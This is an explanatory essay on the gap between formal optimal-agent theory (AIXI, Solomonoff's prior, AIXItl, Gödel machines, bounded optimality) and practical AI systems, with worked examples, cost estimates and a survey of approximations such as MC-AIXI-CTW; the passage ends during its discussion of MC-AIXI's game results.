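# The gap between formal models of optimal agents and building capable AI systems

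## What is an optimal agent on paper?

In artificial intelligence, an optimal agent is a decision-maker that collects as much reward, on average, as any decision-maker could with the same information. The best-known mathematical definition of one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The definition fits on a single line and assumes only that some computer program could simulate the agent's surroundings. It therefore covers a slot machine, a game of chess and, if the laws of physics are computable, the physical world. The theory that Hutter and others have built around AIXI and its variants is called universal AI.

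AIXI is a mathematical definition, and no program can calculate its choices, however much time and memory the program has. Today's AI systems came mostly from engineers who trained large neural networks on data and kept what worked, not from AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). If he is right, the remaining work is largely engineering. But if the definition leaves out most of the difficulty, it has little bearing on when general AI, a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, will arrive. Judging between these views requires knowing what the definition contains.

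### Reward and expected utility

The theory divides the world into an agent and an environment, which is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximise the total reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this to testing animals. Nobody can explain a goal to a rat, so the experimenter rewards some behaviours with food. The theory takes the reward as given, so whoever sets up the problem has to supply it.

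The agent needs to maximise its total reward, not just the next reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of a chess agent that gets a reward of 1 when it wins a game and nothing at any other time. If it considered only the next reward, it would rate most moves equally and play terribly.

Decision theorists express the same aim with a utility function, a rule that scores whole histories or outcomes by how much the agent wants them. For AIXI, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Since the agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, it judges actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In an example from Legg and Hutter, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time,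 and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Guessing "one" therefore has an expected value of 50 cents, compared with 25 cents for either alternative, so the best policy is to always guess "one".

That calculation needs the probabilities. If the coins might be biased, the player has to learn them, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do so. The player gives each hypothesis a weight, multiplies it by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the player starts with equal weights on "both coins are fair" and "both coins always land heads", and then sees two heads. That result has probability 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the weights move from 1/2 each to 1/5 and 4/5, and the player should switch to guessing "two". After another pair of heads, the weights are 1/17 and 16/17.

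### Solomonoff's universal prior

Bayes' rule determines how an agent updates the weights on its hypotheses, but the agent also needs starting weights, and if it knows nothing about its environment, it cannot get them from data. It cannot weight all hypotheses equally, because there are infinitely many and the weights must have a finite sum. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a general answer, which is to give every computable hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more.

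Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for simplicity with an intelligence test question in which the test-taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and then it produces 58. Both rules fit the given numbers, and people choose 10 because "add two each time" is the simpler rule.

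Solomonoff's theory formalizes this by representing each hypothesis as a computer program and measuring simplicity by the program's length in bits. A program of length *l* gets the weight 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The complexity of data is usually measured in a similar way, by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. For example, a very short program can produce a string of a million ones, but a typical random string can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself.

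Coin flips give a concrete justification for the halving. Suppose they determine the input to a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The machine runs a particular program of *l* bits only if all *l* flips match it, which has probability 2^−*l*. No valid program may form the beginning of a longer valid one. This condition settles where each program stops and guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1. The universal prior of a piece of data is the probability that the machine, given this random input, produces output starting with that data. This equals the sum of 2^−*l* over all programs that produce such output.

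Solomonoff showed that if any computable process generates a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the true probabilities and those predicted from this prior have a finite expected sum, even over an endless sequence. That sum is at most a constant plus about 0.35 times the complexity of the process, which is the length of its shortest description in bits. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the predictor ends up with the right probabilities without being told what kind of process it faces.

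The choice of universal machine affects the weights, since a hypothesis that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. The difference in length is at most the length of an interpreter that translates between the two languages. Its effect disappears in the limit of unlimited data but may matter early on, when the agent has seen little.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI is what one gets by taking the ordinary rule for maximising expected reward and putting a version of the universal prior, extended to environments that react to actions, where the known probabilities would go. In the form Hutter gave in 2012, the action at step *k* is:

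$$
a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}
$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. The present step is *k*, and the agent's last step is *m*. *U* is the universal machine, *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

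**The sum over programs.** Each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ in response to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The total serves as a probability for that whole history. Because the history includes the steps that have already happened, the sum excludes any program that fails to reproduce the past observations and rewards. AIXI learns only through this elimination, which is what Bayes' rule reduces to when each program predicts with certainty.

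The formula can represent chance because, as Hutter points out, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. A program with ten particular coin results written into it needs about ten more bits than a program without them. Its weight is therefore multiplied by about 2⁻¹⁰, which is the probability of getting those ten results from a fair coin.

The agent adds up the rewards in brackets, which run from now until step *m*. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

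AIXI's formula alternates between maxima and sums because the agent acts, sees the environment's response, and only then chooses again. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over the possible responses, using the weights from the programs. Each maximum picks the action with the best average. Chess programs search in a similar way, taking the best move for one side and then the best reply for the other, but AIXI uses a weighted average in place of the opponent's reply.

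The **arg max at the front** gives the action that achieves the best value, not the value itself. The agent takes that action, receives the actual observation and reward, and repeats the whole calculation for step *k* + 1.

The weights in the formula do not add up to 1, but they do not need to, because rescaling them would multiply the value of every available action by the same factor without changing their order.

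The line contains no physics, no language and no list of useful skills. The sets of possible actions and perceptions, the machine *U* and the lifetime *m* completely determine AIXI's behaviour, apart from ties between equally good actions. Hutter describes an AIXI robot as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, and thinks it would need a teacher at first to avoid running out of battery.

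### A worked example with two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, and the agent knows this. Lever B gives a reward of either 1 or 0 on each pull, and the agent considers three programs that could describe its behavior. "Always 0" is 2 bits long, "always 1" is 3 bits, and "1 twice, then always 0" is 5 bits. Real programs would be longer and AIXI would consider infinitely many, but the calculation would work the same way.

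The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, or 8/32, 4/32 and 1/32. Dividing each by their total, 13/32, gives probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

With one pull left, lever B gives a reward if either the second or the third program is true, so its expected reward is 5/13, or about 0.38. Lever A gives 0.5, so the agent pulls A.

With two pulls left, the agent tries B first. If B pays, "never pays" is ruled out, and B will pay again under both remaining programs, so the agent pulls B again and ends with 2. If B does not pay, only "never pays" remains, so the agent goes back to A and ends with 0.5. The expected total is 5/13 × 2 + 8/13 × 0.5 = 14/13, or about 1.08. Starting with A earns 0.5 but gives no information about B, so the agent would pull A again and end with 1.

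The agent has explored without any built-in curiosity. A first pull of B has a lower expected reward than a pull of A, but it is the better choice because the agent can use the result to choose its second pull. The order of the maxima and sums in the equation accounts for this by letting each choice depend on earlier results. An agent that had to commit to both pulls in advance could do no better than A twice, since B twice has an expected total of only 10/13 and one pull of each gives 23/26. The extra 1/13 comes entirely from choosing the second pull after seeing the first. Some practical learning systems add a bonus for novelty to encourage exploration. AIXI needs no such bonus, and it stops exploring when further information would no longer raise its expected reward.

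Suppose B has paid twice and the agent is considering a third pull. The agent now assigns probability 4/5 to "always pays" and 1/5 to "pays twice and then never". This is the same four-to-one ratio as at the start, because both programs predicted the two payments. The agent's confidence that B will keep paying therefore comes entirely from "always pays" being two bits shorter.

The example also shows how much the agent's choice depends on the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. It chose A when it looked one step ahead and B when it looked two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at step 640. Which agent is better depends on how many steps are counted,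 and the mathematics does not determine what that number should be.

A common remedy is to drop the fixed end and multiply each reward by a constant factor below 1 for every step of delay. But a factor of 0.95 gives an agent that plans only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead. Hutter also considers horizons that grow with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age *k* do not usually plan more than about *k* years ahead. He calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

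### What "optimal" means here

The exact claim is narrower than the word suggests. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, put it this way: no other agent has a higher expected total reward when one averages over all computable environments, with the universal prior as the weights. AIXI does not get the best result in each environment. The levers show the difference, here with two pulls:

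| Truth about lever B | Weight | Total from A twice | Total from B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | 8/13 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always pays | 4/13 | 1 | 2 |
| Pays twice, then never | 1/13 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 14/13 |

In the likeliest of the three worlds, the optimal agent earns half as much as one that never touches lever B.

Legg and Hutter judge a choice by what the chooser had reason to expect. In their example, a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying "yes" wins the note and saying "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any sensible person is saying "yes" every time. But the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A person too dim to have spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer.

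No agent, however clever, can avoid this problem. Hutter proves this with a pair of environments in which the first action, 0 or 1, leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In one environment 0 leads to heaven, and in the other 1 does. The agent cannot observe anything beforehand that distinguishes them, and whichever action it takes first leads to hell in one of the two. No agent can therefore come close to the best possible result in both.

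Good performance is harder to guarantee for an agent than for a predictor. Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee about its total error because its predictions don't affect the sequence and it sees the right answer after every guess. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If exactly one of *N* possible actions earns a reward, and the agent has no information about which one, then for any fixed order of trying them there is an environment in which the right one comes last. Hutter concludes that no agent, including AIXI, can have a performance guarantee that depends only on the complexity of the environment, as the predictor's does.

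AIXI has the highest average under the universal prior almost by construction, since its equation selects whatever action makes that average highest. Hutter also proves that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but he treats this as a minimum requirement, and it is a weak one. The 2003 paper argues for the stronger claim that no agent could learn to solve problems significantly faster, but does not prove it. In 2012 he still described the case as "supported by partial proofs". AIXI's optimality is therefore only as persuasive as its prior, since someone who doubts that simpler worlds deserve exponentially more weight has no reason to judge agents by this average.

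### The Legg-Hutter score

The same average can serve to grade any agent, and Legg and Hutter proposed it as a definition of machine intelligence. They began from informal definitions by psychologists and others, and boiled these down to an ability to do well in a wide range of environments. Breadth is essential to this. If someone changed the rules of chess, they remark, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The score of an agent π is:

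$$
\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}
$$

Here μ runs over all computable environments, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and *V* is π's expected total reward in μ. To keep the totals finite without choosing a horizon, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. If the three lever worlds were the only environments, the agent that tries B first would score 14/32 and the agent that sticks to A would score 13/32. Both scores would be halved to respect the limit of 1.

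The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. A very complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. Legg and Hutter nevertheless weight environments by complexity because they want agents that prefer simple explanations to score higher.

By definition, AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues therefore use it as the top end of a scale on which people, animals and programs would all have a place. They use the score to say what "more intelligent" means when the range of tasks keeps widening, but they do not measure anything with it, as it is as incomputable as AIXI. They acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They add that a more specialised method may well beat AIXI on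 any particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain to appear only as the set of tasks becomes broad enough.

### How present systems come about

Engineers build today's systems in stages, none of which starts from an equation for the best action. First, in pretraining, they adjust a large neural network's internal numbers until it predicts the next item (usually a word or part of one) well across a very large body of text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, a person or program rewards the results, and the training procedure shifts the network towards whatever earned more reward. Finally, developers add ordinary software that lets the network run code, search for information, work with files and use extra computation on a problem before answering. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is itself a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart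 is this whole training process. A comparison with a finished model should use an AIXI that has already seen the same data. Even then, AIXI starts from a prior over every computable world and searches every possible future up to its horizon, whereas a present-day system gets its expectations from the data people happened to have, and any planning it does was learned in training or comes from the surrounding software.

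## Why can no computer run it?

The last sum in the AIXI equation runs over every program that reproduces what the agent has seen so far. To calculate it, a computer would have to run all the candidate programs, and some of them never finish. Suppose a program has run for a billion steps without printing its next output. It may print that output one step later, or it may be stuck in a loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish these cases, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have produced the required output so far, but it has no general way to determine how much weight the remaining programs will add.

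The halting problem rules out an exact AIXI on any machine. Simplified versions avoid this problem and could run on a computer in principle, but they need far more calculation than any computer can do.

### Grades of impossibility

Mathematicians rank incomputable problems by how far they are from being computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out where AIXI falls in this ranking.

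A problem is computable if some program always prints the right answer and stops. It is limit computable if some program keeps printing revised answers that eventually get as close as one likes to the right one, though the output doesn't show when they are close. Anything harder would require a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem.

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine one uses to define it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If AIXI were a program, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of it at each step to predict AIXI's action. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. This environment is also a program, so AIXI gives it some starting weight, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ if it is 500 bits long. AIXI always does what its copy does, so it receives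 no reward and gradually learns to expect none. Eventually the value it expects falls below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ (on a scale where a reward of 1 at every remaining step has the value 1). But a different action would then have an expected value of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, because this environment has predicted everything correctly and has kept at least its starting weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to act differently from its own copy, which is impossible.

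A faster computer therefore won't let engineers run AIXI exactly. However, the theorem applies only to a single program that works for every lifetime *m*. If *m* is fixed, the agent can encounter only finitely many histories, and a finite table with the best action for each would reproduce AIXI perfectly. Such a table exists, but nobody has a method for filling it in.

The original version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. If a computer's estimates for both actions are 0.500 after a year of calculation, the true values may be equal or may differ in the thousandth decimal place. An agent can avoid this difficulty by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

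The other reason involves programs that stop producing output, which the theory can interpret as worlds that end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the world continues forever without any reward. Under the original definition, the second action is better. To apply this rule, an agent would have to know which worlds last forever. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward, whether or not the world ends later. With this change and the margin ε, their infinite-horizon agent is limit computable. The finite-lifetime version, the one in the AIXI equation, needs only the margin. Their results don't settle whether the exact finite-lifetime version is limit computable.

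An engineer could therefore write a nearly optimal agent as an ordinary program. It would run the candidate worlds for longer and longer, revise its choice, and eventually settle on a good action. But the engineer could not tell whether this would take a second or a trillion years, and so would never know whether to trust the current answer. Leike and Hutter still consider this grade a minimum for any ideal of a perfect agent, since anything harder would be "useless to guide practical research". I think this minimum is reasonable, but it still leaves engineers far from a design, because the program's error is unknown.

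The agent is incomputable because it does not know its environment. If it knew the computable probabilities that govern its world, a program could calculate a nearly optimal action and stop. The program would still have to look ahead, which alone can take too much computation to be practical.

### AIXItl, a version that stops

In his 2003 paper, Hutter proposed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. He called it AIXItl, after its limits *t* on computing time per action and *l* on program length.

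Hutter's first attempt removed from the sum every program that was longer than *l* bits or took more than *t* steps. The agent still had to examine every sequence of actions and percepts (observations together with their rewards) up to its horizon. Hutter guaranteed only that it would beat other agents that plan by brute force. He dismissed this guarantee as useless in practice, because a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of thinking time plays very badly.

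AIXItl searches over complete agents instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a rating, which is its own estimate of the reward it will collect from now on. The candidate can arrive at its action in any way at all. AIXItl takes the action of whichever candidate gives the highest rating. Without a further rule, a tiny program that always printed a rating of a million would win every vote. Hutter therefore admits a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its rating never exceeds the reward it can really expect under the universal prior. The whole procedure is as follows:

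1. Write out every string of up to *l*ₚ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which a proof turns up.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Allow each remaining program *t* steps of computing time per action. A program that exceeds this gets a rating of 0 for that turn.
4. Run all the programs on the history so far and take the action of the one with the highest rating.
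5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 4.

A program's expected reward is incomputable, but it is still possible to prove things about it because a computer can approach it from below. Running more candidate worlds for longer only ever adds to the total, so a program that stops after a fixed time and reports the total so far can never overstate its expected reward. With more time, such reports get arbitrarily close to the best possible value, so requiring proof does not exclude good agents in principle.

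Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. He concludes that if some program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl will too, but its computing time will be longer by a very large constant factor.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it concerns provable ratings, which can be far below the reward a candidate would earn. Suppose one candidate would earn 0.9 but only 0.1 can be proved, while another would earn 0.4 and all of it can be proved. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter doubts that a complex program could find good actions without some kind of justification, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into a provable number. Large neural networks are an example, since nobody can prove how much reward one will collect in an open-ended environment. AIXItl may also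 switch candidates at every step, which Hutter compares to taking over a chess game from another player, whose strategy is usually hard to continue.

### What the search would cost

AIXItl needs computing time of the order of 2^*l* · *t* for each action. A limit of *l* = 100 bits leaves room for about 12 characters of text, enough for an instruction like "print(2+2)". There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings of that length. Published estimates for the largest AI training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running each string for even one operation to choose a single action would therefore take over 2,000 times as much computation as such a training run.

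A single operation is also far too little for a program to do anything useful. If each program gets a million operations, the computation of the entire training run is enough to choose one action with programs limited to 68 bits, or about eight characters.

The search for proofs takes even longer, with a time on the order of *l*ₚ² · 2^*l*ₚ, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Proofs of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters, give about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. AIXItl has to do this search only once, but Hutter notes that for any reasonable lifetime it takes much longer than computing all the actions put together.

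Planning by brute force has the same problem. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible percepts, each step has 40 possible outcomes. Looking 20 steps ahead means examining 40²⁰ branches, or about 1.1 × 10³², which is over 200,000 times the number of operations in the training run. For a robot that acts once a second, 20 steps is 20 seconds. In Hutter's first attempt the two factors multiply, giving about 10⁶² operations for one action. AIXItl avoids the planning factor only by leaving the planning to the candidates, each of which must plan within just *t* steps.

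### Why faster hardware does not help

Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, so a computer twice as fast can handle programs one bit longer. In the planning example, looking one more step ahead takes 40 times as much computation.

| Increase in computation | Extra bits of program length | Extra steps of planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 3.7 |
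| 1 billion times | 30 | 5.6 |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 7.5 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, AIXItl could handle programs two bits longer each year, and the planner would gain one step about every two years and eight months. Going from 100-bit programs to one-kilobyte (8,000-bit) programs would take almost 4,000 years, and a kilobyte is still small for software.

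These figures apply to exhaustive search and don't show that every method of finding a good program takes exponential time. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its settings in the direction that reduces its errors, without trying every possible combination. Chess programs discard most lines of play without examining them fully. Such shortcuts work because the problems have structure to exploit, and they give up the guarantee that covers every computable world. How much performance they keep is an empirical question. Hutter expected that removing the factor 2^*l* while keeping full generality would almost certainly be very difficult.

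Part of the difficulty is that the universal prior favors short programs, however long they take to run. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a widely used method of encryption. Anyone who finds the two prime factors of the public key can read the messages, and a program that searches for the factors and then decrypts is very short. AIXI would therefore need hardly any data to learn to read encrypted messages, even though the program would take impossibly long to run. Hutter regards treating learning from data separately from computing time as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. It also means that the theory does not favor faster programs, though speed is much of what an engineer has to worry about.

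One response is to change the prior. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a "Speed Prior" that favours data a computer can produce quickly. The combined probability of all data that no method can compute within time *t* is at most proportional to 1/*t*. Predictions from this prior are computable to any desired accuracy. The justification is that if a machine with limited resources computes our world, results that take a lot of computation should be rare. This assumption is much stronger than Solomonoff's, and Genewein and colleagues still describe versions of AIXI with such a prior as impractical.

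### Machines that rewrite themselves

AIXItl can never improve its own search method, so the enormous amount of computation it needs never shrinks. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which could also change its own search method. *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that takes computing time into account.

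The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current software. As soon as it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current software would also mean continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

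The need for a proof is again the weakness. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so there may be useful rewrites that the machine cannot adopt. A real machine would also miss any whose proof it could not find in time. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, humans cannot do much about it either. But people often adopt unproven improvements by trying them out and keeping the ones that work.

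Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and replaced the proof with a test. They argue that proofs are out of reach for almost any realistic change. For instance, a tool for running software tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Their system is a coding agent that consists of a large language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent modifies the Python code but not the model.

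The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks at first, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

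After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would not have found that agent.

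Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had merely adapted to the tests. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never seen during development. This was about twice the first agent's score. The best Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the redesigned code scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original code 19.0%. At least some of the improvements were therefore general. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents had also become better at modifying themselves.

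The system falls well short of Schmidhuber's proposal. It could not change its language model or the procedure for choosing parents, a run took about two weeks, and the result was worse than the best closed-source agents of the time. A change that helps on a few hundred tasks is also not guaranteed to help elsewhere. But the system produced a much better program after trying only 80 candidates, whereas an exhaustive search could not get through all the programs of 12 characters. The difference comes from the language model, which had learned from existing code what a sensible change looks like.

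Others have since extended the idea. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some newer systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### The best program for a given machine

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has claimed that intelligence is a problem only because resources are limited. An agent with unlimited computing power could try everything, so it would not need rules of thumb or analogies, which are useful because they give decent answers without trying everything. Schmidhuber similarly calls dealing optimally with limited resources the "Grand Problem" of AI.

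No finite amount of computing power is enough for AIXI, so "unlimited" in the claim has to mean infinite. Hutter also points out that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because someone would first have to define those problems precisely. He thinks AIXI provides the definition and so reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", but if Goertzel is right, those questions are most of the problem.

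Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) puts computational limits into the definition of an optimal agent. Perfect rationality means taking the best action at every instant, which no real agent can do because working out the best action takes time. AI researchers had usually settled for programs that find the right action eventually, but Russell and Subramanian object that such a chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could also try to calculate which calculations are worth doing, but that takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem.

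Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of actions. For a machine *M* and an environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

$$
p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M}V(p,M,E)
$$

where 𝓛_M is the set of programs that *M* can run, and *V* is the value of what happens when *M* runs *p* in *E*. Any delay while the program is thinking counts against it, because the environment does not wait.

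Suppose a machine has two seconds to answer a question. An exact program needs ten seconds, so it misses the deadline and scores nothing, while a rough one needs one second and is right 80% of the time. The rough program is better here, though the exact one would be better on a machine ten times as fast. The best program for the slow machine need not resemble the exact one.

Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal program can always run on the machine. Since 𝓛_M is finite, a best program must exist. But the definition identifies it only once we know the value of every program, and doesn't tell us how to find it. A machine with room for a one-kilobyte program has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ candidates, and comparing even two of them requires knowing how the environment will respond, which AIXI was supposed to learn for itself. Similarly, the finite table of AIXI's best actions exists, but nobody can fill it in.

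Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. For more complex systems they propose a weaker standard, modelled on classical complexity theory, which disregards constant factors in computing time. This makes the proofs easier, but constant factors can be decisive in practice. One example is the 2^*l* in AIXItl's running time, which is constant for a fixed *l*.

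They also suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that programs designed to find the right action eventually may be poor starting points for finding good bounded programs. If so, speeding up an approximation of AIXI could be the wrong way to build a capable system. Hutter hopes instead that researchers can derive useful specialised models by restricting AIXI. But he acknowledges a serious objection. Evolution may have used an enormous amount of computation to put information that guides human reasoning into our genes, and there may be no faster way to obtain it. In that case, he writes, it would be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

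## How close have working systems come to the theory?

Hutter hoped that researchers could restrict AIXI until it became practical. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues tried this in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010). Their agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play several small games almost perfectly. Other researchers start instead from the large neural networks that engineers have already built, and argue that pretraining approximates Solomonoff's predictor, although nobody designed it to do so.

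### Restricting AIXI until it runs

The AIXI equation uses a sum over programs for learning and alternating maxima and sums for planning. Veness and colleagues replaced each part with a method that needs less computation.

For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" (Veness et al., 2011) replaces the set of all programs with a much simpler set of hypotheses, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the few bits before it. Each hypothesis is a tree. One tree may use none of the earlier bits, while another uses the last bit and, only if that was a 1, the bit before it. Even with a limit of five bits, there are 458,330 such trees. Context-tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm from data compression, averages the predictions of all the trees and gives smaller trees more weight. Because the trees share branches, CTW evaluates each branch only once and can compute the average exactly,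 with a number of steps per bit proportional to the maximum depth of the trees.

Suppose each tree predicts the next bit from at most one previous bit. There are then only two trees, each with a starting weight of 1/2. The data are 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, with the first bit serving only as context. For the tree that uses no previous bits, the counts are four ones and four zeros. For the other tree, they are four ones after a 0 and four zeros after a 1. Both trees add one half to each count before calculating probabilities, so after the final 0 the second tree gives another 1 a probability of 4.5/5, or 0.9. Over the whole sequence, the second tree has assigned 70 times as much probability to the data as the first, so its weight is now 70/71. The weighted average of the two predictions gives a 1 next a probability of about 0.89. AIXI uses the same Bayesian learning, but its starting weights depend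 on program length instead of tree size.

For planning, Veness and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently improved computer Go. The agent uses its predictor to sample one future at a time and keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. It more often samples actions that have a high average or that it has rarely tried. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the values that full planning would give. The brute-force planner in the previous section needed about 10³² branches to look 20 steps ahead, whereas 500 sampled futures of that length take 10,000 simulated steps. In the experiments, the agent typically sampled 500 futures and looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead.

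An agent that looks only four steps ahead can't count any benefit of exploring that comes later, so Veness and colleagues had to force theirs to explore. At first, it acted at random at least 90% of the time, and this share shrank by a constant factor at every step.

### From rock-paper-scissors to Pac-Man

The agent started each game without knowing the rules and received only bits that encoded its observations and rewards. Veness and colleagues listed how much experience it needed to play almost optimally. For four of the games, the best possible average is easy to work out from the rules or already known:

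| Game | Steps of experience | Average reward per step | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | about 1.08 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 0.06 | about 0.056 |

In Tiger, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the gold, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. The best strategy is to listen until one door has two more reports in its favour than the other, then open it. The agent's score is slightly above the best possible long-run average because luck affects the result of a test of only 5,000 steps.

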